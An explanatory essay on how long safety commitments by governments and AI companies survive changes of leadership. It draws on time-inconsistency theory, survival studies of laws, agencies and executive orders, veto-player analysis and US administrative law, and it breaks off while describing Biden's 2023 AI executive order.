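# How long safety commitments last when governments and leaders change

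## What a safety commitment is and the ways it can end

A safety commitment is a public statement by a government or company that it will take or avoid some action to reduce a risk. Governments promise stricter inspections after an accident or sign declarations at summits, and companies publish rules for their own products. The people who make these commitments often leave office within a few years, while the risk may last for decades. A commitment is durable if it is still in force, and people still carry it out, after the people who made it have left or lost power. Much of the theory comes from economics and from climate policy, where governments have set targets for 2050 that few of today's ministers will be in office to meet.

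Safety commitments in artificial intelligence (AI) come from a fairly small group of companies and governments. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models of their time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the developer's own rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The British government runs UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* recorded the change of name in February 2025, along with reports of coming cuts at the US AI Safety Institute. The American institute later became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and changed its name again in 2026. The European Union and China write their own rules, and in the United States both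 the federal government and the states legislate. Governments also meet at a series of summits. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* treats the change in title from "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 to "AI Action Summit" by early 2025 as a sign of how fast political interest shifts.

### Credible, carried out, durable

People who argue about a commitment often confuse three questions: whether anyone had good reason at the time to expect its author to carry it out, whether the author did so, and whether the commitment outlasted the author. The answers differ more often than one might think.

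In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to balance the federal budget by 1991, with automatic spending cuts if the government overspent. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca 1997) uses the law as an example of a commitment that was never credible. Congress had exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts and kept the power to change the schedule, which it did in 1987. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion. The commitment fails the first two questions even though it was law.

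Members of the 1992 United Nations climate convention promised to hold greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) points out that they specified neither the means nor a timeline. The convention is still in force more than thirty years later, and it is hard to identify a day on which any member broke that promise. *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2009) notes that the more leniently one reads the goal, the more credible the promise to meet it becomes. Because few actions would clearly break a vague commitment, its long life is weak evidence that it continues to bind its members.

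Conversely, a promise can be credible and kept by the person who made it, but not durable. For example, a minister may carry out a promise fully for three years, only for the next minister to drop it within a week.

### The forms it takes

The form of a commitment determines what it takes, at least on paper, to end it.

| Form | What it is | What ends it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader states an intention in public | Nothing formal; the leader stops repeating it |
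| Manifesto pledge | A party tells voters what it will do if it wins | Nothing formal; voters may object at the next election |
| Executive order | A president instructs the agencies of the executive branch | Another order from the same office |
| Statute | A legislature passes a law | Repeal or amendment, or a court ruling |
| Treaty | States make promises to one another under international law | Withdrawal, often after a notice period, or a new agreement |
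| Company policy | A company publishes rules for its own conduct | A new version from the same company |
| Company promise to a government | A company, alone or with its rivals, tells a government what it will do | The company's withdrawal, unless a law or contract backs the promise |

A commitment's strength depends on how many veto players (people or bodies whose agreement a change needs) stand in the way, so the forms lower in the table are not always stronger. Any form can be broken. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that this is because rules have no physical force and stop holding when enough people stop believing that they hold.

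### Six ways for one pledge to end

Suppose a minister pledges that "all frontier models will be tested by a public body before release". The government sets up a testing institute with fifty staff, which tests each of the first four models for six weeks.

Reversal is the open, formal withdrawal of a commitment, by repeal, by revocation or by a new version that drops it. For example, a later minister might tell parliament that testing is now up to the companies. Because a reversal is public, newspapers can report when it happened and the pledge's supporters know whom to blame.

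Another authority can also override the pledge. A court might rule that the institute has no legal power to hold up a release, or a national legislature might forbid the tests if the pledge came from a state or province. The ruling or law is public too, but an outsider may need help to recognize that, for example, a judgment about commercial secrets has ended a safety measure.

Replacement by a weaker commitment is harder to spot. The government publishes a modernised framework under which the institute will test "the highest-risk systems, where appropriate". The new text still includes the word "test", and the government probably describes it as an improvement in its press release. An outsider can see the change only by comparing the two texts and checking which of the first four models would still have to be tested.

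Losing money or staff can end a commitment in practice without changing its text. For example, the institute's budget might fall by half and its best testers might take jobs at the companies, so that a test that used to last six weeks now lasts three days. The accounts will show the budget cut, perhaps a year late, but not what the shorter test missed.

A commitment can also end through reinterpretation, even if its budget stays the same. For example, officials can decide that "tested" includes reading the company's own results, and that giving a model to two hundred business customers is not yet a "release". If they put these decisions in internal guidance, almost nobody outside the institute and the developers will know about them.

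A commitment lapses when people stop carrying it out but nobody withdraws it. For example, the ninth model comes out in August, when the institute is short of staff, and no one asks for it. The same happens with the tenth. No document records the end of the pledge, and there is no specific day on which it ended. Cuts in money or staff often lead to a lapse, but it can also happen without them if it is nobody's job to ask for the models.

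An outsider who watches for announcements will therefore notice reversal and overriding, may notice replacement, and will probably miss the other endings. A list of every frontier model released, with a dated test report for each, would reveal more of them. A missing report shows that the commitment has lapsed, and a report that has shrunk from eighty pages to four suggests that money or staff for testing has gone, or that "test" no longer means what it did.

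Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that policies losing their effect without formal change can matter more than open repeal. Earlier research on the welfare state had looked mainly at formal changes to existing programmes and had found remarkably few fundamental shifts. Hacker agreed that most American social programmes had resisted open attack, but argued that they had come to cover a declining share of the risks people faced, because work, families and employers' benefits had changed around them. He called this drift, meaning a change in the operation or effect of a policy without significant change in its structure. Opponents who want a policy to drift only have to block updates to it.

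Hacker concedes that some drift is inadvertent, and his evidence comes from one country's welfare programmes, whose popularity made open repeal unusually hard. A little-known testing rule lacks that popularity, so its opponents may find repealing it as easy as letting it drift. But anyone who counts only repeals will still overestimate how long safety commitments last.

The definition of a frontier model is an obvious place for drift in the testing pledge to start. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) traces drift to rigid rules in changing circumstances, including categories that are never updated. Suppose the government defined frontier models by the computing power used to train them, and developers then learned to get the same abilities with a tenth of it. Models with the abilities that worried the minister would then fall outside the pledge, even though it was still in force and its wording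 had not changed.

### Why a sincere promise may still be broken

Governments sometimes break promises in bad faith, but they can also have good reason to break a promise they made sincerely, even if they have learned nothing new and their aims have not changed. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is not the best policy to carry out later. In the classic treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) insisted that the problem does not arise because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

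In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for levees. In the version below, the payoffs are invented and the government cares only about the total.

| Outcome | Settlers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Houses, and the government builds levees | +3 | −7 | −4 |
| Houses, and no levees | −5 | −5 | −10 |

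If the settlers believe the announcement, they compare −5 with 0 and stay away, and the total is 0. But once there are houses on the plain, the government must choose between −4 and −10, so it builds the levees. The settlers can work this out in advance, so the announcement doesn't deter them, even though it was the right one to make. They build and collect their +3, and the country ends up at −4.

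A developer facing a government safety test is in a similar position to the settlers. To prepare for the test, it must give the institute early access and leave time to fix any problems found. If it prepares, the total payoff is 0. If it doesn't, it reaches release day with a finished, untested model and customers waiting. The government can then allow the release, which is worth +3 to the developer and −7 to the public, who are exposed to the risk. Or it can block the release for months, which is worth −5 to the developer and −5 to everyone who had planned around the product. Allowing the release gives a total of −4 and blocking it gives −10, so the government allows it. Developers expect this, so none of them prepare.

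Kydland and Prescott's general version has two periods. Let S be the social objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₂ the policy in the second period, with X₁ and X₂ the functions that describe how people respond. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later choices will follow the same principle. In the second period, that means choosing π₂ so that

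∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The policy that is best from the outset has to satisfy a condition with one more term on the left:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on what people do beforehand, such as when people choose not to build houses or a developer grants early access. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so a government that makes a new decision then leaves the term out. The two policies are the same only if the term is zero, which happens when expectations don't affect early behaviour or early behaviour doesn't affect the outcome.

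Their main application was inflation. A government promises stable prices, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. The government can then reduce unemployment by creating a little surprise inflation. Once workers and firms expect this, the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for the pair's Nobel prize, offers this as an explanation of why inflation stayed high in many countries in the 1970s while governments kept declaring that it would fall. The pattern was already known, and the decade's oil shocks also contributed to it, but the explanation fits governments that seem to have meant what they said.

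The problem arises only with certain payoffs. If the government expected a payoff of −20 instead of −4 from allowing the untested model, it would block the model, and everyone would know that. The temptation to allow it is strongest when the danger from any single model seems modest or uncertain and the drawbacks of delay are obvious.

Repetition also helps. In the example, blocking one model leaves the government 6 worse off than letting it through. If a single refusal convinces developers to prepare from then on, the government is 4 better off at each later release, so two releases more than make up for the loss. A government that expects to be in charge for ten more releases therefore has much more reason to refuse than one that faces an election before the next release.

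This problem can also arise with only one player. Hovi and colleagues describe a person who firmly believes in a long exercise programme but still finds, on a snowy evening, that skipping one session does more good than harm. A government can face the same choice at each release. No single exemption ruins the testing pledge, but a government that grants each one on its merits may have no pledge left by the end of the year.

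### A successor with other aims

In all of these cases the author still wants what he wanted at the start. He may instead change his mind, which is sometimes a good thing. If the tests turn out to catch nothing, he should drop them. A successor who never wanted the tests is another problem. Kydland and Prescott's approach can obscure this difference because it treats today's and tomorrow's policymakers as separate players in a game. But the players in their model share one objective, and a real successor may have a different one.

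Suppose every developer has prepared, and skipping the test would still be worth 3 to the developer. The leader who made the commitment puts the risk to the public at 7, so skipping comes to −4 and he is no longer tempted to do it. A successor who puts the same risk at 1 gets +2 from skipping. He abolishes the test even though every company has complied, and nothing developers do in advance will change his decision.

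Sánchez-Cuenca quotes the political scientist Terry Moe on both of these problems. A governing party can make a deal with its supporters and later renege on it, and it can't bind the governments that come after it. The two problems also have different remedies. A leader's reputation gives him a reason to keep his own commitments, but his successor doesn't inherit that reputation and may even win votes by breaking with the past. This is true after a change of government, when another party or coalition takes power, and it can be true when the same party changes leader or a company appoints a new chief executive.

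Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the contrast with two invented governments. One writes a ban on subsidies to state firms into the constitution because it knows it will be tempted to bail them out. The other writes in a ban on Sunday shopping, which it has no wish to allow, to stop later governments from allowing it. Guarding against a government's own temptation can benefit everyone, as in the move from −4 to 0 on the flood plain, but guarding against its successors may simply benefit one side at the other's expense. Sánchez-Cuenca finds it hard to justify commitments that shield a policy from later democratic decisions. A supporter of the testing pledge has to answer that objection, and it isn't enough to say that the next government might disagree, since voters may have elected it to do so.

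A successor can also weaken a pledge before deciding anything. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of future policy, and so changes what they do now. Developers who expect the new minister to drop the tests will stop preparing for them in his first week, while the pledge is still on the government's website.

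## Starting from how long similar commitments have lasted

Governments are tempted to break their own promises, and their successors are free to drop them. Some kinds of commitment do tend to end early, but others stay formally in place for a century. It therefore helps to know how often commitments of the same kind have survived, which forecasters call a base rate, before looking at who made a particular commitment and how firmly they worded it. Someone who starts with the details can list ten reasons for a promise to fail without knowing whether nine in ten such promises fail or one in ten.

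### Laws that barely passed

In a Stanford paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how long political decisions matter. He tracked more than 800 US state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900 and checked whether each was in force decades later. He included only votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%, as he explains in *How long do policy changes matter*, an online summary of the paper.

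The narrow window is what makes the comparison informative. A measure that wins 80% of the vote differs in many ways from one that wins 20%, starting with how much people like it, so their later fates reveal little about the effect of the vote itself. Measures that get 50.4% and 49.6% are much more alike, and a rainy polling day could have swapped them. Yet one becomes law and the other doesn't. In a regression discontinuity design, the researcher estimates how the later outcome varies with the vote share on each side of the threshold, and then measures the jump at the threshold. If v is the vote share, c the threshold, and Y equals 1 when the policy is in force t years later and 0 otherwise, the effect of passing is

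lim(v↓c) E[Y | v] − lim(v↑c) E[Y | v].

This is the effect of passing only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. The method would fail if, for example, one side could reliably arrange to win narrowly.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrowly failed ones. The gap was 100 points on the day of the vote, because only the passed policies took effect. Many of the failed ones passed at a later attempt, mostly in the first few years or decades, and after that the gap shrank much more slowly.

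The gap between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed matters more than the 80% survival rate alone. If 75% of the narrowly failed policies had also been in force a century later, the survival rate would still be 80%, but the original vote would have made a difference in only one case in twenty. Most of the policies would have been there because later generations wanted them anyway, and could have been lost if that support faded. A safety commitment may have to outlast the people who wanted it, so the more relevant number is how much the original decision raised the chance of the policy being in force a century later. For these laws, that was about 40 percentage points.

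A narrow defeat is often temporary. Gill and Lang (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same design to local votes on land conservation. Places where the first referendum barely failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where it barely passed. Committed land conservation campaigners therefore made up for some of their narrow defeats by trying again.

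Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence of policies mainly to falling salience, a decline in the attention politicians, the press and the public give an issue. Attention tends to be unusually high around a referendum, as it is after a disaster, and later returns to normal. By then few people will spend money and months of work on changing the result, so it stands whether the measure passed or failed. He found no evidence that people changed their minds in response to a policy or that having a policy in place built support for it over time.

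If this explanation is right, results should not last as long on issues that stay in the public eye. Freitas-Groff found less persistence for measures with wide news coverage before the election cycle and for measures that directly affected many people. A policy's importance made no such difference, whether he used his own five-point rating of its impact or official projections of its effect on the state's finances. The effect of public interest was fairly small, though, and persistence looked similar across topics and political leanings.

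*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a theoretical paper on presidents who act without Congress, offers a different explanation, that some policies last because they shift power among interest groups and so reduce later opposition. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Someone who believes in feedback would build up a group that gains from the safety rule, whereas someone who believes in salience might prefer that the rule's opponents forget about it. The evidence from state referendums favours salience, but that doesn't rule out feedback in other settings.

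The study has limits that matter for safety rules. Its main results concern close votes. In a simulation of policies with more than 55% support, Freitas-Groff found that the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller, because popular measures usually pass eventually. He also counts a policy as in place if any version of it is, so a weaker replacement can count as survival. Persistence seems lower where there is more room to negotiate. In Congress, for example, bills that fail often pass later in a weaker form. A safety test leaves such room because a legislature can cut it from six weeks to three, which it can't do with a yes-or-no ban.

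Charities that estimate the value of political campaigns had typically assumed that a successful campaign produced about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100 years. His estimate relies on extrapolation, since his data cover little more than a century, but five years looks far too low for laws of this kind.

### Agencies and programmes

Public bodies have not lasted as long. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 had been terminated. Lewis gives the share as 62%, although 251 out of 426 is 59%. He counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone was not enough, so the British AI Safety Institute's name change in 2025 would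 not count as a termination by his definition.

Earlier scholars thought agencies almost never ended, and Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of 421 had. But Lewis points out that Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, which left out every agency that began and ended between those years. It is easy to make the same mistake with safety commitments, because a list of the rules in force today leaves out those that have ended.

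Lewis's measure was the hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence ends within the next period. For an agency of age t,

h(t) = lim(Δt→0) Pr(ends by t + Δt | still alive at t) / Δt.

The annual termination rate is roughly the share of agencies existing on 1 January that are gone by 31 December. It also uses data from agencies that still existed when the data ended. One founded in 1990 contributes about seven years of survival, and the researcher doesn't have to treat it as either permanent or terminated. Lewis recorded 251 terminations over 6,550 agency-years, an average of about 3.8% a year.

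The hazard was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was 236% higher, or more than three times as high, when control of both Congress and the White House had passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Lewis controlled for war, unemployment and several other factors, but these are still associations. For example, Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad support.

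Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell published a similar study of federal programmes in 2010. According to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered and eliminated programmes at a higher rate when control had switched between parties. Terminations jumped in Reagan's first year in office, when Republicans also gained the Senate, and cuts rose again in the 1990s under a new conservative majority.

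A discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives yearly figures from the same research. In each of its first ten years, a programme had about a 1% chance of being terminated and a 4 to 5% chance of being either terminated or substantially changed. At those rates, Congress would terminate about one programme in ten over a decade, and would terminate or substantially change between a third and two fifths of them.

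About 15% of programmes ended within 20 years, and those that survived the first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged. The discussion also cites Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's book *Congress in Reverse*, which found that a law's risk of repeal rises for some time after the president signs it. The risk to a new commitment may therefore peak some years after it is made, which matters in AI policy, where almost every commitment is new.

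Older policies can be less likely to end even if age itself doesn't protect them, because weak ones tend to end early. Imagine 100 commitments, of which 50 have a 20% chance of ending each year and 50 have a 1% chance. The average chance is 10.5% at first. Ten years later, only about five of the weak commitments are left, along with 45 of the strong ones, and the average has fallen to 3%, although no single commitment has become safer. A ten-year record is therefore good evidence that a commitment was strong from the start, but weaker evidence that a fragile one will become stronger if its supporters can keep it alive for a while.

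### Presidential orders

A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive order with a signature, as President Trump did with President Biden's AI order in January 2025. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. The data supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends on both its own fixed characteristics and changes in the political climate.

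Most executive orders survive, even though they are easy to revoke. Researchers later extended Thrower's series to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders, and found that about three quarters had never been revoked. A non-ceremonial order had about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the successor came from the other party. New presidents revoke orders selectively. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, records that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama rescinded nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

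These figures probably make a controversial order look safer than it is. Many executive orders deal with routine administration and give a new president no reason to revoke them, while an order that the successor campaigned against is much more likely to be revoked than 11% suggests. An order can also stop mattering before it is revoked. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House called them obsolete or inactive. Many had presumably been inactive for years while researchers still counted them as in force. The data also lack a comparison group like the narrowly failed referendums. As Freitas-Groff notes, a low rate of repeal doesn't show whether another president would have issued the same order anyway.

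### Election pledges

These records include laws, agencies and orders only after someone has acted to create them. Many safety commitments start as a line in a manifesto, so they can fail earlier, if whoever wrote the line never acts on it.

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries (ten in Europe, plus Canada and the United States). It found that parties that went on to hold executive office at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges, and in some cases well over 80%. The average for the US president's party was just over 60%. Parties that governed alone fulfilled more of their pledges than parties in coalitions, which need their partners' agreement.

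Most people would have guessed a lower figure. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in a preprint of the same study, cite a survey that asked people in 33 countries whether members of parliament try to keep their election promises. In 31 of those countries, more people disagreed than agreed.

The good result is partly due to how the researchers defined a pledge. They counted only promises detailed enough to test, which would include the minister's testing pledge but not "we will take AI safety seriously." Parties that foresee obstacles may also promise less, which would raise their score. And "at least partly" is a broad category, since a government that promised to test every model and tested half of them might get credit.

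More importantly, the study measures whether parties kept promises while they were in office, not whether the results lasted after they left. Its closest evidence on whether they lasted is that parties that ended up in opposition had a substantially smaller share of their pledges fulfilled. Some of those pledges were still fulfilled, partly because the winning party had promised something similar. A testing pledge in both main parties' manifestos therefore has a better chance of surviving a change of government than one that only the current government has made.

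### Turning a record into an estimate

These records can supply the numbers for a simple forecast. Let h be the yearly hazard in ordinary times, n the number of years, q the extra risk at each change of government, and k the number of such changes. The chance that the commitment is still in force at the end is

(1 − h)ⁿ × (1 − q)ᵏ.

Take a yearly hazard of 1% and an extra risk of 20% at each change of government. Over ten years with two changes, the result is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8², or about 58%. With other values, over the same ten years and two changes, the chance of survival is:

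| Yearly hazard | 5% extra risk per change | 20% extra risk per change | 50% extra risk per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 58% | 23% |
| 4% | 60% | 43% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% | 22% | 9% |

In the original example, ten years of ordinary risk reduce the commitment's chance of survival to 90%, and the two changes of government account for the rest of the reduction. The chance would be 72% with one change and 46% with three. For a commitment like this, time is better spent on the electoral calendar than on the exact yearly hazard.

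Using Lewis's average of 3.8% a year for h and then adding a large q would count the same risk twice, because that average already includes agencies that ended because a hostile party took over. In about 46% of his agency-years, the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. If the hazard was 67% higher in those unfriendly years, a rough calculation gives about 2.9% a year under a friendly president and 4.9% under an unfriendly one. Over a four-year term, about 8% fewer agencies would survive under an unfriendly president than under a friendly one. If the hazard more than tripled, as it did after a complete switch of control, roughly a quarter fewer would survive. An extra risk of 20% is therefore high for an ordinary change of president but reasonable for a complete switch of control, at least for agencies.

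The formula also assumes that each change of government adds the same risk. But a commitment that survives its first hostile government is probably one of the stronger ones, so its risk at the second change should be lower. If the extra risk fell from 20% at the first change to 10% at the second, the estimate would rise from 58% to 65%.

A forecast for a promise that nobody has acted on yet must also include the chance that the government carries it out. If that chance is 60%, and the commitment then has a 58% chance of lasting ten years, the overall chance is about 35%. If the party has a record of keeping 80% of its pledges, using that rate instead raises the overall chance to about 46%. Because these inputs are rough, it is more honest to give a range than a precise figure.

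### How well the records fit AI safety

The referendum results apply most directly to AI safety rules that are already law, because a law usually stays in force until someone gathers a majority to remove it. A summit declaration lapses through inattention because someone must keep choosing to carry it out, so the survival rate of close referendums is a poor guide to how long one will last. A new testing institute is more like the agencies Lewis studied, and a president's instruction is more like the orders Thrower studied.

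Even for AI laws, the referendum figures may be too optimistic. AI gets far more news coverage than a typical state ballot measure and could affect almost everyone's work, and both traits predicted less persistence. Attention to AI also may not fade as it usually does, since each new generation of models gives the press and politicians a reason to return to the subject. That gives supporters more chances to strengthen a rule and opponents more chances to remove it. But Freitas-Groff found only modest differences between more and less prominent issues, and much of AI law consists of technical duties that few voters will ever hear about, such as reporting requirements, which may outlast a prominent ban in the same act.

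A law that nobody repeals can still lose its effect through drift. Freitas-Groff suggests that, because laws last so long, their effects may depend more on whether technology makes them obsolete than on whether politicians repeal them. He mentions that transformative AI could cut a policy's effects short. When he dropped arguably obsolete policies from his data, persistence went up, because legislatures often repeal such policies. But many obsolete rules remain in law, and AI changes much faster than most of what states regulated in the twentieth century.

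The calculation can include the chance that a rule becomes outdated as a separate risk. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that new technology takes the most dangerous models outside the rule's definitions and nobody updates it. The chance of avoiding this for ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Multiplying that by the 58% chance that the rule is still in force gives about a 20% chance that it is in force and still covers the models it was meant for. With numbers like these, a supporter would gain more from a good procedure for updating the rule than from protecting it against repeal.

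No comparable series exists for company policies. Freitas-Groff guesses that they persist less than public policy, but says he is very uncertain. Company emissions targets have a longer record, but they are a different kind of promise, and the oldest frontier safety policies date only from 2023. A few years without a withdrawal would be weak evidence that these policies last. If ten companies had each kept a policy for three years, it would still be hard to rule out a 9.5% chance of each policy ending in any given year, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no endings in those thirty policy-years. Only about 37% of the policies would then last a decade. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the companies watch one another, and if one dropped its policy the others might soon follow.

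## Working out who can undo a commitment

Survival rates describe whole classes of commitments. To judge a particular commitment, it helps to list the people who could end it and find out what each wants. The table shows who can undo each main legal form of commitment in the United States, from easiest to hardest.

| Form | Who can undo it | How | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The speaker or a successor | Saying something else, or nothing | At once |
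| Executive order | The sitting president | A new order | A day |
| Agency guidance | The head of the agency | A new memo or notice | Days to months |
| Regulation | The agency | A new rule, after public comment | Usually a year or more |
| Recent regulation | Congress and the president | A resolution of disapproval | Weeks to months |
| Statute | House, Senate and president | Repeal or amendment, usually with 60 Senate votes | Months to years, often never |
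| Constitutional rule | Two thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | A new amendment | Years |

A court can also strike down any binding rule in the table except the constitutional one.

A president who revokes an order doesn't have to explain why. Agencies must give reasons for many decisions, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the law imposing this duty doesn't cover the president. Guidance, in which an agency explains how it intends to use its powers, is nearly as easy to change. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, announced that it would no longer pursue companies for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The FTC had two members when it made this change, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026).

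At the other extreme, Americans have repealed only one constitutional amendment, the ban on alcohol, which lasted almost fifteen years. The ranking also varies between countries. A British government with a secure majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a statute within a year or so, because the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them. A British AI statute would therefore be easier to undo than an American one with the same wording.

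### How a regulation can survive a new president

A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers Congress has given it. The agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite and consider public comments, and publish a final rule with an explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires this procedure, known as notice and comment, for repealing a rule as well as for making one. An agency head who wants to repeal a predecessor's testing rule must therefore go through the whole process again. In the meantime, the old rule still binds companies, although the agency may do little to enforce it.

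Opponents of the repeal can then sue, and the courts will ask whether the agency had good reasons. The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the Carter administration required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration postponed the requirement by a year, then repealed it in October 1981. Officials argued that carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives.

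In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this explanation. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it hadn't considered doing so. Four justices added that a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits. New officials may therefore act on their own priorities, but they have to address the evidence and the obvious alternatives. The Transportation Department issued a new requirement in 1984, and Congress required airbags by statute in 1991.

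The Court applied the same test in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), this time to a programme that had never gone through notice and comment. A 2012 memo allowed people who had come to the country illegally as children to stay and work. The first Trump administration tried to end the programme in 2017. By five votes to four, the Court ruled that officials had failed to consider keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits, and had ignored the roughly 700,000 people who had planned their studies, jobs and families around the programme. Nobody disputed that the department could end the programme with a better explanation, but the ruling delayed that long enough for the next president to take office and keep it.

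These protections depend on someone being willing and able to sue. State Farm had a financial reason to sue, because insurers pay less when cars are safer. A rule on testing AI models may have no such defender. Developers are unlikely to sue to keep a duty they don't want, and a member of the public may struggle to show a judge that the repeal has harmed them personally. Someone designing a safety regulation could therefore ask who would lose money if it were repealed.

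The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quicker way to remove new regulations. Both houses can cancel one by simple majority if the president signs the resolution, and the agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress has about 60 days in session to do this. If the session ends before then, the next Congress gets a new period of the same length, which usually lets it cancel rules finished since the previous summer. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own administration's rules, so the Act mostly threatens those of a predecessor. Congress used it successfully only once before 2017, and then 16 times in 2017 and 2018. A regulation is therefore more likely to survive a change of government if the agency finishes it by the spring of an election year.

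### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policies are most stable when changing them requires the agreement of actors who want very different things. In a hypothetical example, AI safety rules range in strictness from 0 (no rule) to 10. The present rule is at 6, the president wants 2 and the House of Representatives wants 3.

The Senate is harder to place on the scale because 41 of its 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. If senators are ranked from the one who wants the weakest rule to the one who wants the strictest, a bill to weaken the rule needs the support of the sixtieth, called the pivotal senator. In this example, the pivotal senator wants 7.

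Each actor accepts a new policy only if it is nearer to what that actor wants than the present rule is. An actor whose ideal is i will therefore accept a policy x only if

|x − i| < |6 − i|.

| Actor | Ideal | Policies the actor would accept instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2 | From 0 to just below 6 |
| House | 3 | From just above 0 to just below 6 |
| Pivotal senator | 7 | From just above 6 to just below 8 |
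| Pivotal senator after an election | 5 | From just above 4 to just below 6 |

With the senator at 7, no change is acceptable to all three, so a statute stays at 6. If the same rule is in an executive order, the president can move it to 2 in a day. The next president might want 8 and could move it there just as quickly.

Now suppose an election moves the pivotal senator to 5. All three would accept anything between 4 and 6, so the president and the House can weaken the statute to just above 4. They still can't repeal it, because the senator prefers 6 to 0.

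The House doesn't affect this result. If it wanted 1 instead of 3, the statute would still end up just above 4. Adding actors who want a weak rule doesn't make a strict one safer, so just counting veto players can mislead. A forecaster should look for the actor with a veto who is most satisfied with the present rule, and estimate how long that person will stay in office.

Veto players can also keep a weakened rule from being strengthened again. Suppose the statute has fallen to 4.1 and voters then elect a president who wants 8. The House still wants 3 and won't accept anything stricter than 4.1, so the new president can't restore the statute to 6.

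The example assumes that the rule stays in place if the actors fail to agree. But if a public testing institute needs new money every year, its budget may fall to 0 without an agreement. Suppose its present budget pays for testing at a strictness of 6, and the senator is back at 7. When the alternative is 0, the president will accept anything below 4, the House anything below 6, and the senator anything on the scale. The result is somewhere below 4, even though the same three actors would have left a statute at 6 unchanged. An institute's legal mandate can therefore be much safer than its budget, although Congress often extends the previous year's funding for a while, which reduces the effect.

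Actors can also trade across subjects. A senator who wants a strict AI rule may accept a weaker one in a bill that funds something else they care about. The Senate can also avoid the filibuster through a procedure called reconciliation, which lets it pass certain changes to spending, revenue and the debt limit by simple majority, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains. A statute is therefore most vulnerable when its opponents can attach a change to a budget or defence bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

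### What survived of Biden's AI order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the US government's most extensive action on AI safety up to then. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and what their safety tests had found. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. He also gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, such as writing guidelines for testing models and rules for the government's own use of AI.

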